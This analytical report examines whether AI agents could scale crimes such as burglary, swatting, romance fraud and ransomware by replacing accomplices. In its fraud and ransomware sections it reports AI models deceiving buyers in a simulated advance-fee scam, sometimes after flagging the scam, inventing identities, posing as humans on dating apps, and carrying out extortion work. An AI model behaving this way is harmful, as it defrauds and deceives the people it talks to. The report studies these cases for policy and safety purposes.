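The gains from having a partner are also doubtful. Research reviewed by Bright and colleagues found that most burglars start out working with others but do so less with each further offence, and that joint offending was riskier and less profitable than working alone. *It's better to be alone than in bad company*, a 2026 experiment on simulated burglary, found that pairs spent longer in a virtual house than lone participants and took less per person. Its participants were not experienced burglars, and the paper recommends repeating the experiment with prisoners. Still, if burglars can manage without partners, AI agents that make partners unnecessary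 will not produce more burglaries.

Some accomplices bring something the offender lacks, and it need not be labour. D'Alessio and colleagues found that about a third of the American incidents in which juveniles offended in groups in 2023 also involved an adult. They suggest that adults may supply weapons, vehicles or knowledge. Software can supply some of that knowledge, but not a vehicle.

Comparing cities of different sizes is a better test of whether partners are scarce, because partners are easier to find in larger cities. If scarcity limits crime, crimes that need more partners should increase more steeply with city size. *Modeling the origin of urban output scaling laws* (2017) compares seven types of crime and finds this pattern in two independent sets of crime reports. This is the most direct support for the idea that a shortage of accomplices limits some crimes, but it is far from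 conclusive. Average group sizes differed little between crimes, and the records understate them because often only one offender is arrested or listed. Big cities also have more strangers and more things to steal, which may increase robbery more than other crimes.

### Perhaps targets and guardians matter more

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed the main rival explanation, routine activity theory, in 1979. They argued that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The guardian may be a police officer but is more often a neighbour or someone at home. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen while living conditions improved. Part of their answer was that more homes stood empty during the day as women went out to work, and that televisions and other valuables had become light enough to carry. Crime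 could therefore rise a great deal with no change in the number of people willing to commit it.

If the theory is right, how easy it is to find accomplices may matter less than how many people are exposed to crime and who is looking after them. For burglary and homicide, its predictions match the table's, because AI agents do not leave more houses empty or bring more people into contact with potential killers. It also predicts more fraud as people do more banking and shopping online, so a rise in fraud would not show which of the two explanations is correct.

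Harassment and hoax calls are a better test. Phone numbers and addresses have been easy to find for decades, and the people who answer emergency calls are still in place. If these crimes become much more frequent just as agents become able to make the calls, it will be hard to attribute the increase to changes in targets or guardians. Refund claims can be tested by comparing shops. If false claims fall at a shop that tightens its checks but keep rising at a laxer competitor, the difference would have to come from the guardians, because cheap labour would be available to fraudsters at both. The four questions cover targets but not guardians, so the forecast for refund claims is one of the less secure.

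Recent trends in youth crime mostly favour Cohen and Felson. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Trends in Juvenile Offending*, juvenile burglary in the United States fell by 62% between 2016 and 2022, and juvenile robbery by 45%. Young people often commit both crimes in groups, and both fell even though smartphones had presumably made it easier than ever to arrange to meet friends. One possible reason is that teenagers were spending more evenings at home. But that would have left fewer houses unguarded and also fewer accomplices available, so these trends do not clearly distinguish between the theories.

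A defender of routine activity theory could also count every agent as another likely offender, although the original theory took the supply of offenders more or less as given. With that change, the theory would fit any result in the table and so would no longer make a competing prediction.

### What experts expected in 2019

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell et al., 2020) reports a similar ranking of threats, made before today's language models existed. At a workshop in February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies, including the police, rated 18 possible crimes on harm, the criminal's gain, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The overall score was the lower of two sums, harm plus gain and achievability plus difficulty of defeat, so a crime ranked high only if it was both damaging and likely to succeed.

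Six crimes reached the top group: fake audio and video of real people, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (deceptive messages written for each target), disruption of systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Impersonation ranked first, and events have confirmed at least that this type of crime would occur. By November 2025, Axios's *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* was treating voice-clone fraud as a present problem. It cited a security company's figure that deepfake fraud attempts rose by 3,000% in 2023. That figure doesn't measure losses, and percentage increases tend to be large when a crime starts from almost nothing.

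The delegates doubted that large-scale blackmail was achievable, because it needed so much data and a combination of several AI techniques. That objection has weakened now that a single language model can search a company's emails for secrets, as Carlini and colleagues showed. The delegates put cyberattacks by systems that learn in the middle group, partly because they were unsure the attacks would work. That ranking now looks too low. Axios reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's AI tools in a September 2025 campaign to automate breaches of companies and governments. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. The sale of fake AI products, also in the middle group, resembles a scam that Hughes and colleagues found on forums, where sellers pretended to resell access to models.

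Of the threats the workshop ranked high, crimes involving driverless vehicles have materialized least. The workshop reasoned that a terrorist would no longer have to recruit drivers, so one person could carry out several attacks, which is an early version of the argument about coordination. In late 2025, Axios was still saying that hacked cars might drive themselves away to be broken up for parts, not that they had. Small robots that help burglars get into houses ranked low in 2019, which agrees with the forecast for burglary here.

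The delegates also put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group. They thought it could do great damage to a victim but could not really be scaled up, because each case centres on one person. This conflicts with the prediction about mass harassment, which assumes that an operator can give hundreds of people such individual attention at once.

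## What happened when one caller could send armed police to hundreds of places?

Swatting is making a false emergency report meant to send armed police to an address. Each target takes a separate conversation, yet by 2022 one caller could reach more than a hundred places in a few weeks, without AI agents and apparently without local accomplices. This suggests that a crime that centres on one victim at a time can be scaled up, which the experts who met in 2019 doubted.

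Internet telephony made it possible for one caller to send armed police to hundreds of places. An emergency number connects a caller to the centre that serves the place he is calling from. Before internet phones, someone who wanted police at schools in fifty towns on the same morning needed helpers in those towns or many long-distance calls to police stations. With an internet phone, he could reach all fifty towns from his bedroom for almost nothing. Swatting is therefore something like a natural experiment, in which one obstacle to coordination disappeared before AI agents could do the talking. It is an imperfect one, because home addresses also became easier to find over the same years and hoaxers gained an online audience.

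### Two callers and a hundred targets

Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. That is about five a week. He claimed to have planted bombs or to be about to start shooting, and his targets included schools, universities, religious institutions and officials. He made the calls partly for fun and partly as a business, and he advertised his fees on social media. In February 2025 a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, which is about four days per call.

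Thomasz Szabo, a Romanian, led an online group that had made such threats since late 2020. Its largest spree began on Christmas Eve 2023 and lasted into January. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Romanian Citizen Pleads Guilty to ‘Swatting’ Numerous Members of Congress* lists the group's targets as more than 75 public officials, four religious institutions and several journalists. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) instead counts 61 officials and about 40 private citizens for the spree. In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Szabo to four years in prison.

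Szabo's group is weak evidence that swatting on this scale still needs accomplices, because prosecutors attribute the spree to two callers. *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree* (Kunzelman, 2026) identifies them as Filion and Nemanja Radovanovic, a Serbian whose case was still unresolved in April 2026. Filion's case and Szabo's therefore overlap, and adding their totals would count some calls twice. The two callers reached about a hundred targets in roughly two weeks. Szabo seems mainly to have encouraged them and had some say in choosing targets, rather than doing much of the work. Prosecutors wrote that he and his followers found swatting more entertaining than their earlier trolling because they could watch its effects. In this respect they resemble the teenagers who commit burglaries because their friends are watching.

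Szabo had no grudge against his targets. He told Radovanovic to pick them from both political parties because "we are not on any side." Prosecutors charged a juvenile over a wave of hoax calls to American universities in August 2025, and he or she seems to have had no grudge either. CBS News' *Juvenile charged with swatting call at Villanova University, other institutions in Pennsylvania* reports that the juvenile chose institutions at random and had no connection with any of them. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* attributes calls to at least ten universities in five days to the suspect's group, Purgatory. When a crime takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, boredom or a small fee can be reason enough to commit it. This matters for the forecast that mass harassment might stay rare because few people hold a grudge against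 hundreds of others. More people may be willing to harass strangers as harassment gets easier.

### One phone number, 125 places

NPR's *Those fake active shooter calls to schools?* has the most detailed record of how such a caller works, based on the log of one internet phone number. In April 2022 a man using that number told a sheriff's office in Louisiana that there was a suspicious backpack in a high school classroom. He claimed to be a student but sounded like a grown man. The school evacuated, and searchers found no bomb.

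The log covers 40 days and 437 calls, about 80% of them outgoing. The caller reached 125 places in 19 states, nearly all of them schools, police, fire departments or emergency dispatchers, and sometimes dialled the next number four seconds after hanging up. He made more than three-quarters of his calls on three days, working six to eight hours on each, so he must have averaged one call every four to six minutes on those days, including redials. That is probably close to the limit for one person, and AI agents could remove that limit.

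On his busiest days, the caller targeted only a few states. On 5 April he called places in North Carolina and Ohio, and on 21 April he called 80 places in Louisiana, New Mexico and Arizona. NPR infers from the speed of the calls that he had a list ready. Even this concentration of calls did not bring a national response. The Louisiana investigator saw no sign that federal authorities were paying attention, and she took the case as far as she could alone. Records suggested that the calls came from Ethiopia, though the caller may have been elsewhere.

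That autumn, 182 schools in 28 states received false reports of threats in less than six weeks. NPR compared recordings and found that the voice, accent and story in several of them were markedly similar to the spring caller's. He could conceivably have made all the autumn calls himself, since he had reached 125 places in about the same length of time that spring. Like a fraudster, he depended on a company that could cut him off. TextNow, the phone company that provided the spring number, then banned the accounts involved and stopped serving Ethiopia.

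Federal warnings have also changed. The FBI (2025) said a swatting incident could be isolated or part of a larger coordinated effort. In an update dated 4 August 2026, the FBI reported that the targets had shifted from private individuals, whom the caller might dislike, to schools, hospitals, government offices and other public buildings. It described these incidents as part of a coordinated effort to target many places across the country at the same time. It did not say who was coordinating them, how many there had been, or whether they came from one group or several.

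Similar reports continued that autumn. *Four Wisconsin School Districts Face Same-Day Threats* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes threats or related disruption in four districts in October. Authorities classed two of these as swatting. *A widespread, multi-jurisdictional hoax* (Everett, 2026) describes fake threats that disrupted schools in five Alabama cities in November. One person with a telephone could have caused either episode.

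### Why police go even when they have doubts

On 21 April the caller rang 80 places. A dispatcher in one of them heard about a threat to a school in her own area, and nothing in the call revealed that he had just told a similar story to someone in another state. To her it was a local emergency for local responders to handle. If the report turned out to be false, her agency had what looked like a single hoax to investigate, although it was part of a campaign.

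Dispatchers can notice signs that a call is a hoax. WUWM (2023) reported that dispatchers in Nebraska were suspicious at once when the caller named a classroom and a teacher that did not exist. The FBI lists other signs, such as vague or changing answers, mispronounced place names and a caller who seems to be reading from a script. Perhaps the most useful sign is that nobody else is calling, because a real shooting usually produces many calls. But the FBI advises people to weigh these signs together, since a frightened witness can also be vague, and the first call about a real shooting is briefly the only one.

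Police also run to the school when the dispatcher doubts the call, according to James Turgal, a former FBI official who spoke to ABC News. In 2013, American emergency centres took about 600,000 calls a day, and a representative of their national association told Bookman (2013) that operators start by treating every call as genuine.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a full response costs $10,000 and that failing to respond to a real shooting leads to one additional death, valued at $10 million. Sending the police is worthwhile if more than one such call in a thousand is genuine, so a dispatcher should send them even knowing that 99% of these calls are hoaxes. The calculation leaves out the harm that armed officers may do at the address. That risk is a reason for them to approach more carefully, but seldom a reason to stay away.

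The $10,000 figure has some basis. During the 2023 spree, one of Szabo's subordinates boasted of more than 25 swattings in a day and of wasting over $500,000 of public money in two days, which works out to about $10,000 per call if he kept up that pace. He had every reason to exaggerate, and nobody appears to have audited his numbers. But $10,000 is more than a hundred times the $50 to $75 that a seller called Torswats was charging customers in 2023, according to Vice.

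Swatting puts people in danger, which is worse than the money it wastes. The Justice Department says that Filion's calls made police and dispatchers unavailable for other emergencies. In some cases officers entered homes with weapons drawn and detained the people inside. The Week (2024) counted at least two deaths from swatting, one from a police shooting and one from a heart attack. Future Policing's *AI and Swatting* mentions an officer in Massachusetts whose gun went off by accident during a hoax at a school. These harms don't shrink when hoax calls take less money and effort to make, because police must respond to each hoax, even if one person makes a hundred calls in a day.

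### How common is swatting?

The United States has no complete national count of swatting incidents. The best recent evidence is a survey that APCO International, an association of emergency communications workers, ran with its partner the Public Safety Threat Alliance from December 2025 to January 2026. Of the 766 respondents, 641 (84%) had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year, including 68 who had dealt with more than ten, according to the Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). Another 65 reported none, and 60 could not say because they had no means of tracking incidents.

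People who had experienced swatting were probably more likely to answer the survey, so 84% may be too high for emergency centres in general. The Alliance describes a "statistical surge" but concedes that a single survey cannot measure change over time. Agencies define swatting differently and may log it as a false alarm or as misuse of an emergency line. Most respondents (598) pass incidents to local investigators, but only 152 notify the FBI, and 277 said no outside body tracks their data. For this reason, 445 respondents wanted a unified national database.

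Other counts cover particular kinds of target or short periods:

| What the figure covers | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents, an estimate that Fox News reports | 2011 | about 400 |
| All incidents, from the same estimate | 2019 | over 1,000 |
| Schools that received false reports, from NPR's search of local news | 13 September to 21 October 2022 | 182 |
| Verified school swatting calls, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance | 2023–24 school year | over 850 |
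| Incidents at the 641 affected survey respondents, taking the lowest number in each answer band | One year, to the winter of 2025–26 | at least 1,821 |

The last figure assumes that each respondent works at a different centre. Each source in the table counts something different, so the figures don't establish a steep rise, although swatting has very probably become more common. Bursts of incidents also distort counts over short periods. Fox News' *AI component of ‘swatting’ incidents is 'frightening'* cites a security organisation that documented nearly 200 incidents at Jewish facilities within 24 hours in December 2023. A handful of callers could produce an apparent national trend in a week, and the arrest of one could end it.

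### What has AI added?

The clearest addition to swatting so far is the synthetic voice. Vice reviewed 35 recordings that Torswats had posted online by April 2023 and found that all but two apparently used one. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed that calls about a local high school used an automated or synthesised voice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* notes that nobody has identified the tool, so it may have been ordinary text-to-speech software. Future Policing links the name Torswats to Filion, the California teenager whom police arrested. If that link is correct, his case is an early example of swatting with synthetic voices as well as internet telephony.

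By 2026 reports of AI-generated voices in false emergency calls were common. NAAG, the National Association of Attorneys General, says that the FBI and major news outlets warned in 2025 that their use was growing. The APCO survey recorded 262 reports of such voices, which staff identified by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. These judgements could be wrong, since a bad line or a person reading aloud can sound robotic and a good synthetic voice may pass unnoticed. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) cites evidence that people detect synthetic speech much less reliably when a recording mixes it with real speech. The 262 reports therefore show that dispatchers often suspect synthetic voices, but they don't measure how many calls use them.

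It is less clear whether these voices lead to more swatting. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, argues that they let people instigate swatting more often and that attacks at scale could overload the police. Vice similarly suggested that synthetic voices let Torswats work at scale with little effort. But Torswats seemed to be changing the voice's words almost in real time to answer the dispatcher's questions, so a person still had to attend to each call and could presumably handle only one at a time. The caller in NPR's log reached 80 places in a day, apparently with his own voice. A synthetic voice may make callers bolder, but it saves little labour unless software also conducts the conversation.

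In a fully automated campaign, software would place the calls, respond to the dispatchers and go on to the next target without a person directing it. No public account up to early December 2026 seems to document one. The closest is the Public Safety Threat Alliance's mention of "automated bomb threats" against election offices in 2025. The Alliance did not explain what was automated, and the phrase would also fit a program without AI that sends the same message to a thousand addresses. The FBI did not mention AI in its August 2026 notice.

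This absence is only weak evidence that no such campaign has happened, because few agencies compare their calls. AI agents can already hold such conversations, so a lack of technical ability is probably not the only obstacle. Telephone records would be the best place to look for a campaign. The log that NPR obtained shows someone finishing one call before dialling the next, as a person must. If records showed dozens of simultaneous conversations between one operator's accounts and different dispatchers, software would almost certainly be doing the talking.

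## Can AI agents replace the workforce of a fraud operation?

Fraud reached an industrial scale before AI agents existed, partly through forced labour. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia traffic people into guarded compounds and force them to write to strangers all day. Squire cites a 2023 estimate from the UN human rights office that criminal groups have forced hundreds of thousands of people to run online scams this way. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), groups that use forced labour commit most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud.

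A compound solves several of the problems that Reuter thought kept illegal firms small. Captive workers have little chance to inform on the boss, their supervisors sit in the same building, and they cannot demand extra pay for the risk of prison. The managers also buy protection from local authorities, an arrangement similar to the exception Reuter made for corrupt police forces. But captive workers need a building, which AI agents would not, and a building full of prisoners is hard to hide and becomes a liability once the authorities stop cooperating.

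### How a compound divides the work

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is a study of romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the rest included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

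The work has three stages. Workers first message many people, find out each one's job, family and investment experience, and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then write to the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, following a playbook and posing as a character such as a successful woman in the beauty industry. Once a target trusts the character, senior staff take over. They show the target false profits, allow a few small withdrawals, press for larger deposits and invent fees when the target tries to get the money out.

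Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar to see how much of this work AI could take over. They used insiders' accounts, staffing data and floor plans sketched by trafficking victims. They found that about 260 people, or 87% of the staff, worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so managed the division, took the scam victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

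The paper describes the 87% as labour "readily susceptible to automation", which goes further than the evidence. The figure is the share of one division's staff who mainly write scripted messages, and nobody tested how much of their work software could do. If software could do all of it, the division could earn the same money with about an eighth of its staff, or fewer, since some of the remaining 40 supervise the 260 who write messages. To earn much more, it would need more senior staff to take the money. Insiders consistently told the researchers that this last stage was too important to leave to software.

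Compounds already use AI heavily, but as a tool for their workers. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. Fewer than 35% described experiments in automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported that software ran the whole trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

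### Would a model take the money?

Cost is no obstacle in the simpler fraud that Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tested in November 2026. A seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire gave ten commercially hosted models ordinary instructions to play the seller and did not try to defeat their safeguards. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, 1,200 in all, and played both seller and buyer.

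The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third exchange. Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12 in computing, or about 2.5 cents per payment. In the table, a seller "took part" if it neither refused the task nor broke off to warn the buyer.

| Simulated buyer | What persuaded the buyer to pay | Seller took part, out of 300 | Buyer paid in advance |
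|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to send the money to | 255 | 227 (89%) |
| Progressive | Also a delivery date and terms that stayed the same | 260 | 227 (87%) |
| Cautious | Also one reassurance, such as paying half on delivery | 253 | 233 (92%) |
| Guarded | Some sign of a real person who could be found again | 236 | 50 (21%) |

Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 did not refuse the task, but they nearly always agreed to let the guarded buyer pay on delivery, which protected the buyer. Other models invented an identity. Kimi K3 gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and was paid in all 16, though a human buyer might have called the number before paying.

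Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Muse Spark stopped to warn the buyer in 55 of its own. The other eight models took part in almost all of theirs. For a fraudster who can choose among models, the most compliant one matters more than the average.

Recognising the fraud did not reliably stop a model from committing it. In 472 conversations, the seller's messages or private reasoning identified the exchange as a possible scam, and in 133 of these the seller still took the buyer's money. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accounted for 65 of the 133. The true total may be higher, because Squire could not read the reasoning of GPT-6.1, which took payment in 90 conversations. The models tended to consider their own honesty and not the buyer's risk, and one reasoned "I do intend to deliver" although it had no furniture.

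The experiment is good evidence that models will do the work of a fraud operation, but only weak evidence that people would pay. Squire instructed every buyer to want the furniture and told it that it was in a simulation. When the same model plays both sides, the results also can't distinguish a persuasive seller from a gullible buyer. Some buyers made mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. In 35 conversations, buyers played by Muse Spark suspected that a genuine safety warning was an attempt to hijack their instructions.

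The test left out accounts and payments, so a real fraudster might also need money mules, but computing is so cheap here that its price would rarely stop him. Insiders could still be right that people were cheaper for romance-baiting, because its conversations are far longer. Suppose a target takes 3,000 replies over two months, at half a cent each because the model has to keep track of a long history. The computing then costs $15 per target, or $225 a month to replace a worker who handles 30 targets at once. A compound may spend little more than that on a captive worker, especially as it recovers some of the expense by overcharging him for necessities. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a small change in the price of computing could determine whether people or AI are cheaper. Gressel and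 colleagues expect falling prices to make AI cheaper.

### Do people trust a model as much as a person?

The same researchers tested the trust-building stage on people. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that used delays and small typing errors to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

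About ten participants installed the app the agent recommended, and four installed the one the person recommended (46% against 18%). Participants also reported trusting the agent more than the person, a statistically significant difference. They sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, they accepted its excuses.

The result is weak evidence that software is better than professional scammers, because the difference was only about six people and the human partners were not professionals. They talked to participants as part of their ordinary university jobs, without the months of practice or the threats that compound workers live with. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and one may have been more appealing than the other. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the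 end, and those who stayed had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

Some of the study's limits suggest that it understates what agents can do. Its participants came mostly from a university community and were probably more used to digital deception than many victims are. Its models were also far weaker than those of late 2026. Most plausibly, an agent can do this stage about as well as a briefly trained person. That would be enough to threaten compound workers' jobs, since the compounds take on people with no experience and give them a script.

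### Does AI teach people to commit fraud?

Someone who has never run a fraud may lack knowledge as well as staff. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI models help such a person. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, advised by police and fraud experts, questioned 14 models about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Each test consisted of 12 fixed questions that followed a crime from planning to expansion.

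A language model scored 20,088 answers on two six-point scales. The researchers had compared its grades with those of human experts. The first scale measured how ready the material was to use, from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that could do the job with minimal human direction. Generic information scored 2, and material fit for immediate use scored 4. The second scale measured how far the information went beyond what a web search would provide.

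The answers scored 1 or 2 on readiness for use in 88.5% of cases and on information in 67.5%. Only 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately, though the share was 22.5% for two open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Mai and colleagues conclude that models gave little help to people who did not try hard to get around the safeguards.

The two studies tested different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Squire's. Mai and colleagues mostly asked models to teach fraud, while Squire had them do a job. Compound workers need to know little about fraud beyond their playbook, so a model that teaches fraud badly could still do their work well. Squire's models were also newer. The 5.6% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a fraudster can use one good script in thousands of conversations.

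Together, the two studies suggest that AI currently helps experienced fraudsters more than beginners. Experienced fraudsters already know how to give precise instructions, recognise a bad reply and arrange the payments. A beginner can use AI to hold the conversations just as cheaply, but still has to learn those skills.

### A dating business with 4,700 artificial people

The best-documented case of software doing this work outside a laboratory is an app studio based in China, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The studio used Anthropic's Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 artificial characters talked to at least 25,000 users in the United States, who paid to keep sending messages. The studio advertised the service as entirely human.

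Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or 169,000 a day. If a full-time worker could write 1,000 messages a day, Claude did the work of about 170 people. That is more than half the staff of the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped.

Even so, the studio recruited real people, about one for every three artificial characters. If that ratio held across all the apps, it recruited about 1,600 people. They followed users on social media and made live video calls, which the artificial characters were instructed to deflect. This reassured users that the people on the apps were real. The studio paid the recruits per task, and a second AI model suggested three replies at a time, so they only had to tap one. AI therefore took over most of the writing in this business and created a smaller, part-time job for people hired mainly to show their faces.

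Safeguards did little to stop the conversations. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model noted the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Gressel and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran three moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The tools raised some false alarms but detected none of the scams, because the friendly messages contained nothing the tools were designed to flag.

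The case does not prove that software could run a scam compound's business. Selling message credits takes small sums from many people, and no one has to persuade a victim to hand over their savings at the end. Anthropic does not report how much the users lost or whether the apps made a profit. It also selected notable cases and can see only how its own models are used. It mentions one related case, from 2025, in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other people already running scams.

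### What do the FBI's $893 million measure?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it classed as AI-related, with reported losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of the center's total and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and romance fraud for $19 million.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. Someone who spent three months messaging a compound worker who was using ChatGPT would usually have no idea, and the FBI says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. If every compound uses AI as routinely as the 34 insiders reported, AI had some part in most of the $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud. The definition can also overcount, because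 a victim who paid for a worthless "AI trading program" would presumably mention AI even if the fraudster had used none.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a larger estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, which puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This is not independent evidence, because it is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. Multiplying the FBI's figure to account for unreported crime does not correct its definition of AI-enabled fraud, which misses cases where the victim never noticed the AI.

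Neither figure can show a trend yet, because the FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024. An increase in the 2026 figures could mean that more crimes involved AI, or only that more victims suspected its use.

### Fewer workers, busier workers or new offenders?

AI could change fraud in three ways, and each would leave different traces.

| Main effect of AI | Number of workers | Victims per worker | Number of separate fraud businesses |
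|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces workers | Falls | Rises steeply | Changes little |
| It makes workers more productive | Steady or rising | Rises | Changes little |
| It adds new offenders | Very few in each new business | High from the start | Rises |

The evidence up to late 2026 is strongest for the second effect. Every insider Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described workers who used it, and none described a compound that had replaced its writers. The dating apps show that replacement is already possible where the sums are small and no skilled person is needed to finish the conversation. New offenders are the least documented. Squire's experiment suggests that a lone beginner could now have AI conduct the conversations for a few dollars, but Mai and colleagues found that models gave beginners little other help, and Hughes and colleagues saw little disruption on the crime forums.

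If AI makes captive workers more productive, fraud compounds may traffic more of them. Suppose a worker costs a compound $500 a month and brings in $2,000. If AI doubles what he brings in, each additional worker becomes more profitable, and managers have a reason to traffic more people until they run short of targets or senior staff. Trafficking would fall only once software could do the work without him for less than $500 a month. The price compounds pay traffickers for a new worker would therefore be a useful statistic, since it should rise if AI makes workers more productive and fall if AI replaces them.

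Counts of workers alone could mislead, because police raids also empty compounds. A better test is whether a compound's accounts send as many messages after a raid removes most of its writers. If they do, software was probably writing the messages. AI companies could also search their records for accounts that hold hundreds of conversations at once, faster than any person could read them. The best source on new offenders would be court files, which would have to show more people convicted of defrauding hundreds of victims with no staff and no earlier connection to organised fraud.

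## Has AI let one person extort many organisations at once?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom. Attackers usually copy the files too and threaten to publish them, and some now skip the locking. A ransomware crew is typically a chain of specialists who may never meet, unlike workers in a fraud compound, who share a building. An access seller finds a way into a company's network and sells it. A tool maker supplies the software, and often the website where stolen files appear, for a share of the ransom. An intruder, known as an affiliate, buys the access, rents the tools and carries out the attack. A negotiator then bargains with the victim.

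Each handover gives somebody a chance to cheat. An access seller can sell two crews the same way in, and the crews then interfere with each other. A tool maker who collects the ransom can keep the affiliate's share, and an affiliate who collects it can hide the payment from the tool maker. A negotiator can settle for $300,000, report $200,000 and keep the difference.

Partners can also disappear. RansomHub, then the dominant supplier of tools, shut down without warning in April 2025. Its affiliates, who had been attacking about 75 listed victims a month, lost their platform, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025*. Many seem to have moved to a competitor, Qilin, whose monthly victims rose from 35 to almost 70. Coveware handles extortion cases for victims. Its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a crew that broke off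 negotiations for weeks in January 2020 and later blamed a virus that had sickened the whole team, which Coveware thought was a bad excuse until the COVID-19 pandemic began.

Replacing the access seller with software saves little money. The training organisation SANS puts tracked payments to access sellers at $14 million a year, up from about $1 million in 2020. Victims paid $820 million in ransoms in 2025, according to figures from the tracing company Chainalysis reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The payments to access sellers are under 2% of that total. The average price of access has fallen from about $1,400 to $439. An offender who works alone gains more from keeping the whole ransom and having no partners who could cheat or inform on him.

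### One offender and 17 organisations

*Threat Intelligence Report* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an offender who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not lock any files. His ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also says some demands exceeded $500,000.

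The model did some of the work at every stage. It searched for ways in, helped write malware, operated inside victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also used victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic does not describe it bargaining with anyone, so the evidence that it replaced a specialist is weakest for the negotiator.

Anthropic doesn't mention any payments either. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports that in Coveware's cases from the third quarter of 2025, 19% of victims paid when attackers had only stolen data. At that rate, about three of the 17 organisations would have paid. If they met demands within the range in the ransom notes, one person would have kept the full $225,000 to $1.5 million.

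### Two hundred organisations through one supplier

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also covered the dating apps, describes larger cases. ShinyHunters is a loose collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. One of its suspected affiliates broke into a company that provides software to other businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected access tokens, which keep a user logged in to an account, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

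But the victims' shared supplier, rather than AI, explains much of the figure of 200. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus broke into Klue, another software provider, and took millions of records about many of its customers. Coveware's account of that attack does not mention AI. Criminals who breach a provider also often send their demand to the provider, so 200 affected organisations may mean only one extortion attempt.

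Attacks on separate organisations are better evidence that agents let an offender handle more victims. A Russian-speaking attacker in the same report targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one approach with small changes to try to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. That is a lot for one person, but the activist wanted to expose political opponents, not to collect ransoms.

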